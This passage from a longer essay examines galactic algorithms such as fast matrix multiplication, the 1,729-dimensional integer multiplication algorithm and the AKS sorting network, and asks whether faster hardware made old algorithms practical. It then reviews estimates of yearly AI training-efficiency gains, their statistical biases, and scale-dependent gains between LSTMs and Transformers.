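Gallager's codes, path tracing in films and the plain neural networks that recognized handwritten digits in 2010 needed little more than faster hardware to become practical. On a fast enough machine, the original methods give most of the benefit. Later ideas slightly improved Gallager's codes and considerably reduced the computation needed to render films. The digit networks also needed a newer technique, training on distorted images.

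AlexNet and path tracing in games needed new methods as well as faster hardware. A network trained on a 2012 graphics chip with only the methods of 1989 would have learned more slowly and made more mistakes on new photographs. A game that traced one path per pixel and had no way to remove the noise would be unplayable. Credit is hard to divide between the hardware and the new methods because removing either one would remove most of the result.

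The kind of chip mattered more than raw speed for first-order linear programming and the factoring records of 2026. Faster ordinary processors also speed up simplex and interior-point methods, so they do little to change which method is fastest. Graphics chips changed the ranking because they favour the method that is easiest to run in parallel, as Hooker's hardware lottery would suggest. The same is partly true of neural networks. A graphics card gave Cireşan's group an immediate fortyfold speedup. Ordinary processors took about nine years to improve that much when SPECint scores were growing by 52% a year, and would need about a century at the recent 3–4%.

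## Old algorithms that faster hardware did not make practical

A galactic algorithm has excellent asymptotic complexity, but nobody uses it to compute anything. Richard Lipton introduced the term, which Ken Regan had coined, in the 2010 blog post *Galactic Algorithms*. One of his examples is Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's method for checking whether a network contains certain forbidden patterns. The number of steps grows modestly with the network's size, n, but the leading constant is enormous. David Johnson joked that for any network that fits in the known universe, he would prefer an algorithm that takes n⁷⁰ steps to one that takes a constant number, if the constant was one of Robertson and Seymour's.

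Neural networks and Gallager's codes became practical once machines were thousands or millions of times faster, which happened within a few decades. Galactic algorithms would need far larger speedups.

### Matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total. For 2-by-2 matrices, that is eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, but it needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. His method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so a program can cut large matrices into quarters repeatedly and save an eighth of the multiplications each time. The total grows as n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of quartering reduce the multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

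Strassen's method for multiplying matrices needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method, even counting additions, once the matrices have at least 16 rows. But *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) reports that earlier implementations on ordinary processors and graphics chips did not become faster until the matrices had between 896 and 20,000 rows, depending on the implementation. Lipton called the method galactic, meaning that it would never be used in practice. This was too harsh, because some programs use it for large matrices.

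Since then, researchers have looked for similar shortcuts for larger blocks. Alman and Yu (2024) explain in *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* why these haven't helped in practice. The smallest known shortcut with a better exponent than Strassen's multiplies 12-by-12 matrices with 1,040 multiplications instead of 1,728. It lowers the exponent by about 0.0117, but the leading constant grows roughly with the square of the block size, so it rises by a factor of (12/2)², or 36. For n-by-n matrices, the new method is therefore faster only if n^0.0117 is greater than 36, which requires about 10¹³³ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe.

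The best exponents for matrix multiplication come from a method that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in full in 1990. Later refinements had brought the exponent below 2.372 by 2024. These methods use a series of shortcuts for larger and larger blocks, and reach the stated exponent only in the limit. Alman and Yu calculated how large the blocks must be in a simple version of the method, using optimistic assumptions.

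| Rows in each block | Exponent |
|---|---|
| About 10⁹⁰ | 2.956 |
| About 10⁹⁰³¹ | 2.562 |
| About 10⁵⁶⁴⁴³ | 2.500 |
| About 10⁹⁰³⁰⁹⁰ | 2.450 |

Even with blocks of 10⁹⁰ rows, the method is worse than Strassen's, partly because it relies on large sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. These sets become dense enough only over very wide ranges, and the matrices have to be exponentially larger than the range. A 2023 proof showed that much denser sets don't exist, so Alman and Yu think a practical algorithm would probably have to avoid this kind of set.

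### Integer multiplication in 1,729 dimensions

Most mathematical software multiplies very long whole numbers with a method that Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published in 1971, which takes about n log n log log n steps for n-digit numbers. *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) describes this method as "far from being galactic". Harvey and van der Hoeven removed the log log n factor with an algorithm that arranges the digits in a 1,729-dimensional grid and takes a Fourier transform along every dimension.

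The number of dimensions comes from their proof. The algorithm breaks each multiplication into smaller ones, and each round multiplies part of the running time by about 1,728/d, where d is the number of dimensions. That part therefore shrinks from round to round only if d is at least 1,729. The proof also requires numbers with at least 2 to the power d¹² bits, and d¹² is about 7 × 10³⁸ when d is 1,729. For shorter numbers, the algorithm uses another method.

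Harvey and van der Hoeven chose this threshold to keep the proof simple and did not try to write a practical program, so it is not the size at which their algorithm would become faster than older ones. They also outline changes that would reduce the number of dimensions to nine, but by the same formula the threshold would still be about 2 to the power of 280 billion.

Even a version with much less overhead would gain little, because the new method saves only a factor of log log n. This factor is about 5 for numbers of a billion bits and about 8 for a number with as many bits as the universe has atoms. If the new method's constant is more than eight times the old one's, it will not be faster on any number people could store.

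### How many doublings a sorting network would need

A sorting network is a list of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. The list is the same whatever the data, which suits circuits and graphics chips. Comparisons that involve different items can happen at the same time, in a single round, so the main measure of speed is the number of rounds. In 1968 Kenneth Batcher published a network that sorts n items in ½k(k+1) rounds, where k is log₂ n rounded up. For a million items, that is 210 rounds.

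In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found a network, known as AKS, whose rounds grow only in proportion to log n, the best possible rate. They didn't work out the constant. Michael Paterson later got it below 6,100, and Chvátal (1992), in *Lecture Notes on the New AKS Sorting Network*, described a version that takes at most 1,830 log₂ n − 58,657 rounds for lists of at least 2⁷⁸ items. It matches Batcher's network when

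½k(k+1) = 1,830k − 58,657

The solution above 78 is k ≈ 3,627, so the crossover size is about 2³⁶²⁷ items. cp4space's *Sorting networks* (2018) calculates the same size. *Galactic Sorting Networks* (2014) gives about 2⁷⁸, but that is just the size at which Chvátal's formula starts to apply. At 2⁷⁸ items, the formula gives 84,083 rounds, compared with 3,081 for Batcher's network.

A desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold 2³² items of eight bytes each, so its memory would have to double 3,595 times to reach the crossover size. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates that 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $9 × 10²¹ in 1946, in today's money, and cost $105 million in 2026. By that estimate, computing per dollar doubled only about 46 times in 80 years, including about 44 times since 1950 if the pace was even. AI Impacts'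 *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gives a figure equivalent to 47 doublings between 1940 and 2014.

If memory doubled at the same pace, 3,595 doublings would take about 6,200 years. But after 234 doublings, or about 400 years, the memory would have to hold as many items as there are atoms in the visible universe. Storing one matrix large enough for the 12-by-12 shortcut would take about 850 doublings, and storing one Coppersmith–Winograd block at an exponent of 2.5 would take about 375,000.

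Better analysis lowered the crossover size far more than hardware could. With Paterson's constant, the crossover was at about 2¹²²⁰⁰ items. Chvátal's version has a constant 3.3 times smaller, which lowered the crossover by the equivalent of about 8,600 doublings of memory but still left it far out of reach.

### Better rivals and slow memory

The crossover size can also rise as machines improve. According to a passage quoted in the discussion below Lipton's post, earlier estimates put the crossover for Strassen's method at 32 to 128 rows. A 2010 study found that the method often didn't help until matrices exceeded 1,000 rows, and that it saved 10% at most even at several thousand rows.

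One reason is that the schoolbook method got faster too. In that discussion, the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher objected that his students program Strassen's method as homework every year and find that it becomes faster than the schoolbook method at matrix sizes in the tens. But they compare it with a simple schoolbook program. Other participants replied that an afternoon's work can make that program about ten times faster, by reusing each number while it is still in the processor's cache and by doing several multiplications with one instruction. Strassen's advantage grows only as n^0.19, where n is the number of rows, so overcoming a tenfold difference in speed takes a matrix of about 155,000 rows. A good implementation of Strassen's method avoids most of this difference by dividing the matrices only a few times and multiplying the pieces with the tuned schoolbook code.

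Memory is harder to get around. Cutting the matrices once saves one half-size multiplication, which is about n³/4 operations, but adds 18 additions of half-size matrices, or 4.5n² operations. During a matrix multiplication, the processor can use each number it fetches many times. During an addition it uses each number only once, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. If each of these additions takes s times as long as an operation inside a multiplication, the method breaks even when

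n³/4 = 4.5n² × s, or n = 18s

The crossover size is 900 rows when s = 50 and 18,000 when s = 1,000, which is close to the range seen in real implementations. Because processors have improved much faster than memory, s has tended to grow. Special-purpose chips could reduce the problem. The circuits proposed in *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* get closer to the theoretical saving than programs on ordinary processors do.

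Limited memory can also keep people from reaching the crossover size. Rome and colleagues found that for 12% of problems, even the most memory-efficient algorithm needs working memory that grows at least as fast as n². A problem with 64,000 items then fills the memory of a 32-gigabyte computer, and doubling the memory raises the limit only to about 90,000. If a new algorithm for such a problem had a crossover size of a million items, memory would have to double about eight times. That would take about 25 years at the recent growth rate of 24% a year, however fast processors became.

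Newer hardware has mostly helped Batcher's sorting network rather than AKS. Programmers often use Batcher's network to sort large lists on graphics chips, while AKS remains unused even where the number of comparisons matters most. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), which looks for circuits that release little heat, rejects AKS because of its large constant factor. The paper instead uses a network that sorts almost every list with about 3.72n log n comparisons, and sorts the rest with Batcher's network.

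### How often hardware rescues an old algorithm

People write histories of algorithms that eventually succeeded and forget most of the failures, except those famous for their theory, so case histories can't show what share of old algorithms faster hardware made practical. Five such algorithms would be half of ten candidates but only 0.5% of a thousand.

The broad surveys of algorithms don't give the share of old algorithms that stayed impractical. Sherry and Thompson didn't record whether algorithms were used, but their check of leading constants suggests that few textbook algorithms had to wait for larger machines. An anonymous commenter on Lipton's post guessed that 95% of the algorithms at the two leading theory conferences, STOC and FOCS, are galactic. Both could be right, since textbook authors pick algorithms worth teaching, while conferences also publish ones that nobody will use.

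Sherry and Thompson's survey could provide a suitable sample. It contains 276 algorithms that were either the first in their family or an improvement, which leaves 163 improvements. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Take every improvement published before 1990, whether or not it became well known.
2. Estimate its crossover size against the best rival of the time, and compare that with the largest problems people could then solve.
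3. For each algorithm that was impractical at first, search software libraries and technical papers for its first real use.
4. Run the original version of each one that came into use on a modern machine, as Karpathy did with the 1989 digit reader, to see whether it needed later ideas as well.

The share of algorithms that hardware alone made practical is the number that work without later ideas, divided by the number that were impractical at first. If hardware alone had made 6 of 60 impractical algorithms practical, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%.

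This sample would still leave out neural networks and path tracing, because the survey covers only exact algorithms. The results would also depend on the cut-off date. Gallager's codes took more than 40 years to come into wide use, so a study in 1990 would have counted them as a failure.

### Practical results from impractical algorithms

Lipton defends galactic algorithms because their techniques may be useful elsewhere, later research may make them faster, and new kinds of computers may suit them better. They can also disprove a supposed limit. In 2026, OpenAI's multiplication algorithm disproved the belief that n log n steps was the best possible.

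*Zig-zag Sort* (Goodrich, 2014) reuses the main building block of AKS, a procedure that moves most of the larger items into one half of a list and most of the smaller ones into the other. Goodrich's network is simpler than AKS and, like AKS, needs only about n log n comparisons. Its constants are orders of magnitude smaller than those of AKS versions that can be built. It could be used to hide the order in which a customer reads data stored on someone else's server. But Goodrich admits that the constants are still not small, and the network loses the main advantage of AKS, its small number of rounds.

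Harvey and van der Hoeven suggest a more practical use for part of their multiplication algorithm. Existing software is considerably slower at computing Fourier transforms when the number of samples is a large prime. Their technique converts such a transform into one that is 25–50% longer but has a length that allows faster computation. They expect the conversion to take little computing time for perhaps a million to a billion samples, and think a well-optimised version could be faster than existing software, although they didn't test it.

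Encryption is a clearer success. In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that lets a computer do any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A commenter on Lipton's post called it galactic in 2010, and the cryptographer Jonathan Katz replied that programmers had already implemented it, though not efficiently. Cryptographers then developed much faster schemes from Gentry's work. Since 2024, iPhones have been able to use one of these later schemes to look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server. This success therefore depended on new algorithms as well as faster chips.

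## How fast AI training has become more efficient, and how sure the estimates are

Researchers estimate how much more efficient AI training becomes each year in three ways. They retrain old and new models to the same target, track the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score, or fit a statistical model of performance against compute, data and date. For language models, the estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

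### Retraining to a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown found that EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet itself had needed in 2012. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become 11 times faster over the same period. Most of the saving came from faster learning, because EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, while each pass took half as many operations.

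The experimenters count the operations themselves, so they don't have to guess how much compute a company used, but their results still depend on details of the set-up. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its inventors had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also let the learning rate of the newer networks fall smoothly instead of in sudden steps, which often made them look two to four times more efficient.

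The choice of target can affect the estimate far more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times for several levels of ImageNet accuracy, counting only each network's first guess. The compute required to reach 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, it halved about every 20 days, which would be a gain of about 250,000-fold a year. An old network might need an enormous amount of compute to reach 88%, if it could get there at all, so almost all of the improvement counts as algorithmic. The same problem arises with the integer programs that no old solver could finish. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months for a harder target than AlexNet's accuracy, similar to their estimate for AlexNet's level, but they checked only one harder target.

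Measuring against a fixed target also leaves out any progress made before someone first reached it. Matching AlexNet with 2011 methods could have taken vastly more compute than AlexNet used, and the factor of 44 doesn't include that saving, so Hernandez and Brown think it may strongly understate progress in image recognition. They found faster gains in translation, where the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to reach the same performance.

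Retraining is too expensive for the largest language models, so most estimates of their progress use models that companies have already trained.

### The least compute for a given score

Alibaba released two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. The yearly gain is

(old compute ÷ new compute)^(12 ÷ months between releases)

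or 10^(12/7.5), which is about 40-fold. Since the newer model did better than the older one, merely matching it should have taken even less compute. But the newer model also writes out much more reasoning before it answers, and this makes it more expensive to use despite its smaller size.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI. At each score level, Scher listed the models that had used less compute than any earlier model to reach that level, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute.

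| Score level | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median over all levels is 16-fold a year. The average, weighted by Scher's judgement of each level, is 57-fold, which is rounded to "60×" in the title. Scher's final estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

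The method goes wrong when two very different models come out close together. In the series for a score of 45, xAI's Grok 3 comes first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet follows about a week later with much less compute. The two companies were already using different methods, so the gap in compute doesn't measure progress made that week. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, improvement.

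Scher distinguishes this kind of progress, which he calls catch-up, from progress by the best developers. A company that is catching up can train on the outputs of an existing model, and it knows that the goal is achievable. The catch-up rate is therefore the right one for estimating how soon other companies can afford to match today's models, but it probably overstates how fast the leading developers are getting more out of each operation.

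### Fitting a statistical model

Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that a model's loss L, its average prediction error per token, follows the equation

L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- Y is the publication date in years, and Y₀ is a fixed reference year.
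- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. (The preferred version leaves it out, because the data are too noisy to estimate it.)
- A and B set the size of the errors due to a limited model and limited text.
- α and β determine how fast those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- a and b determine how fast the same errors shrink each year if N and D stay the same.

A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(a/α) and D by e^(b/β). Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows by the product of the two factors. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

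Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a gain of 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three. When they pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the median hardly moved, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, so much of the uncertainty is about which equation to use. The fast end of that wider range is a gain of 256-fold a year.

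Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this approach in 2022 for image recognition. They estimated a halving time of nine months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months), or an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

Both studies also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in performance among its causes. Algorithms accounted for 25–70% of it in image recognition but only 5–40% in language modelling, where larger models and datasets accounted for the rest. The compute used to train language models had grown about a millionfold since 2014, while better methods, at the fitted rate, were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase. Ho and colleagues caution that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Much of the growth in compute came from higher spending, so these shares don't compare algorithms with chips alone.

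### Estimates since 2025

Newer studies measure more than how well models predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, then works out the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

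To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share methods but differ in size. Within a family, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which would require about 14 times as much compute each year if methods did not change. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. The full calculation also gives 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

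Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark is of little use over a long period, since early models fail nearly everything on it and later ones get nearly everything right. They therefore assumed that every model has one number for its capability and every benchmark one for its difficulty, and that the score depends on the difference between the two. This gives a common scale even for models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

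capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They took k from three generations of Llama models, then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. The yearly gain is e raised to the power Δb/k, where Δb is the rise in b over a year. With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this is about sixfold.

The result is very sensitive to k. The same rise in b would be a 4.4-fold gain with Llama 2's k (0.20) and a 12-fold gain with Llama 3.1's (0.12). Across the three families, the estimates and their intervals run from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the least-compute method, which gave results from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. A simple regression on compute and date gave 20, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40.

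In 2026 Ho reviewed these studies for Epoch AI and guessed that training efficiency, across all stages of training, improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Patel and Han's estimate for better training recipes and text combined is much lower, at 1.57-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
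| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 (three model families) |
| Scher | Catch-up, with a forecast for 2026 | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
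| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 methods and text | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

Patel and Han's estimate has the narrowest interval, but it isn't the most reliable estimate of progress in general, because the interval covers only random error in one experiment with small models and easy benchmarks. Ho's interval is a personal judgement that tries to allow for everything that could be wrong with the studies.

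### Few models and shared data

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, and few benchmarks stay useful for more than a couple of years. Ho, Denain and colleagues had data on 179 models but could use only 12 of them to estimate k. Scher argues that this makes their main method no more trustworthy than the least-compute method, which they put in an appendix.

A model from 2024 usually has both more compute and better methods than one from 2020, so it is hard to separate their effects on its score with a regression. Comparing models within a family that uses the same methods helps, but the k of Llama 3.1 is so far from that of the other two families that the choice of family changes the estimate several-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

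In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes notes that three figures agree closely. The 2024 study found a halving time of about eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year", and the falling price of using open models suggests about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The price-based figure measures something different, though, because the price of using a model needn't fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train it.

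Ho is also reassured that several approaches point to rapid progress. But Whitfill and colleagues, Scher, and Ho, Denain and colleagues all relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates. If those estimates are too high for older models or too low for newer ones, all three results will be too high. Scher got rates of around 200-fold a year before correcting several errors in Epoch's database.

### Whitfill's bias argument

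In the 2024 equation, methods depend only on the date, as if every developer had equally good ones at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the result in either direction. Considering only training text, the yearly growth in effective data is b/β, where b is the effect of time and β is the effect of more text. Suppose the developers with the most text also have the best methods. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation leaves out differences in methods between developers, so β comes out too high and b too low, which makes progress look slower than it was.

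The opposite is also plausible. A developer with excellent methods may already lead the market and see no need for a huge dataset, while a rival with worse methods uses more text to keep up. In that case, the estimate of β would be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much methods differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

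There is some evidence that the error makes progress look faster than it was. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, they would have overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Correcting their overall result by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, far slower than Moore's Law. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. Still, Ho later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

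The later studies avoid part of the problem. Whitfill and colleagues and Ho, Denain and colleagues both measured the value of extra compute within model families that share the same methods, so differences between developers can't distort that number. Both still found gains of several-fold a year, which makes a ninefold error less likely. But their trend over time comes from data on models whose budgets were chosen by the companies that built them. Whitfill and colleagues propose experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Patel and Han came close to this by choosing the budgets themselves, so their low estimate doesn't have this bias.

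### Benchmarks and post-training

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that this inflates Scher's estimate. Shah thinks it is reasonable to say that the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but that this is too high as a measure of catch-up in general. He agrees, though, that the real catch-up rate is above threefold a year.

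Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The most capable models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference is less than three months of progress, and it could easily be due to chance. The test would miss training that helps on all exam-like questions but not in ordinary work, because that would raise both sets of scores. This problem may affect time horizons a little less, because they measure longer pieces of software work.

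The 2024 study leaves out post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict text, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. A review of individual post-training techniques by Davidson and colleagues found that most improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about tenfold for early reasoning models on science and maths benchmarks. Anthropic has put the yearly gain from post-training at threefold, without explaining how it reached that figure. If that were right and independent of a threefold yearly gain in pre-training, the total would be ninefold a year, close to Ho's guess.

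Studies that use benchmark scores include some of these gains, but their compute figures generally leave out post-training. Scher believes post-training was under 10% of total compute for the vast majority of the models in his data, though not for Grok 4. As companies use more compute for post-training, leaving it out will make new models seem to need less compute to train than they do. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which none of the training figures include.

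Forecasts by Scher and Shah could show whether the high estimates are realistic. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from about 4-fold to 63-fold. Shah thinks this target exaggerates the progress that matters.

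### Which conclusions survive

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen substantially, independently of improvements in chips. Retraining experiments show this for image recognition, translation and small language models without relying on a statistical model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) also took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From this comparison, Ho estimates that efficiency rose between two- and fivefold a year.

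A gain of about 1.5-fold a year seems a cautious low estimate for language models, and is roughly as fast as AI chips have improved. For large models with post-training, several-fold a year is more likely, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure. Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over three years. Rates of 20- or 60-fold a year apply at most to catching up on benchmarks.

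The estimates also don't yet show that progress has sped up. Those for 2023–2025 are mostly higher than the threefold rate for 2012–2023, but they include post-training and use benchmark scores instead of prediction error. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change at the start of a chosen year, they found clearly faster progress afterwards only for 2017. For the other years they tried, the difference was usually small.

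A yearly rate also doesn't show how many new ideas produced it. Better data accounts for part of the gain, and some methods save more compute as models grow. Most of these studies assume that a year of progress cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues suspect the reduction could be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they didn't have enough models to check.

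## Whether efficiency gains in AI depend on the amount of compute

Some improvements cut the training compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Others are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run. It might be 6 for a small model and 1,000 for a large one. A textbook algorithm with a crossover size is similar, since its advantage depends on the size of the input.

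Scale-dependent improvements can make progress look continuous when it isn't. Byrnes imagines that developers switch to a better design in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. If the new design's advantage over the old one is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, efficiency seems to have risen another tenfold in seven years, or about 39% a year, even though the algorithm stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this effect accounts for most of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

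### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the gain in small models. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
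| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, the curve applied inside each unit | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

They also built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Testing parts separately therefore exaggerates how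 much each contributed.

The size of the discrepancy is less certain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas individual training runs gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Other studies suggest a threefold gain from better datasets, a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and a roughly twofold gain from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a few of their many parts for each token. The product of these gains and 7.9 is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

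### LSTMs and Transformers

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, must process text one token at a time, in order. It stores all its information about the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Learned "gates" control what the network erases from the memory, what it adds and what it uses for the next prediction.

A Transformer compares each token directly with every earlier one and draws information from those that seem relevant, a process called attention. In training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

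Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, on the same web text. For each kind they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the loss that they assume no model can avoid. A larger α means that extra compute reduces the loss faster.

| Network | A | α |
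|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes the Transformer about 30 times as much compute to reach, its advantage was 29-fold. Based on the fitted curve, an LSTM would need around 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that lower loss, roughly ten times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Even the 29-fold figure therefore seems to involve some extrapolation.

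The gain at any budget follows from setting the two losses equal. If the new network trains with compute C, the old one needs more by a factor of

gain = (A_old ÷ A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

For the LSTM and the retro Transformer, this is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.328. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain.

| Retro Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
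|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

The last row uses the paper's compute budget for 2023, where the unrounded coefficients give 1,309 instead of 1,400. The budget comes from a trend line through many notable models and is well below what GPT-3 used in 2020. If the curves held at larger budgets, the largest developers would have gained even more.

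Extrapolated to smaller amounts of compute, the formula implies that the LSTM would be more efficient than the Transformer below about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. The workstation that trained LeCun's digit reader in 1989 would have needed about five months to perform that many operations. Models that small learn very little language, so the exact figure means little, but it suggests that a Transformer would have had no advantage on the machines of the time.

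### Splitting compute between model size and text

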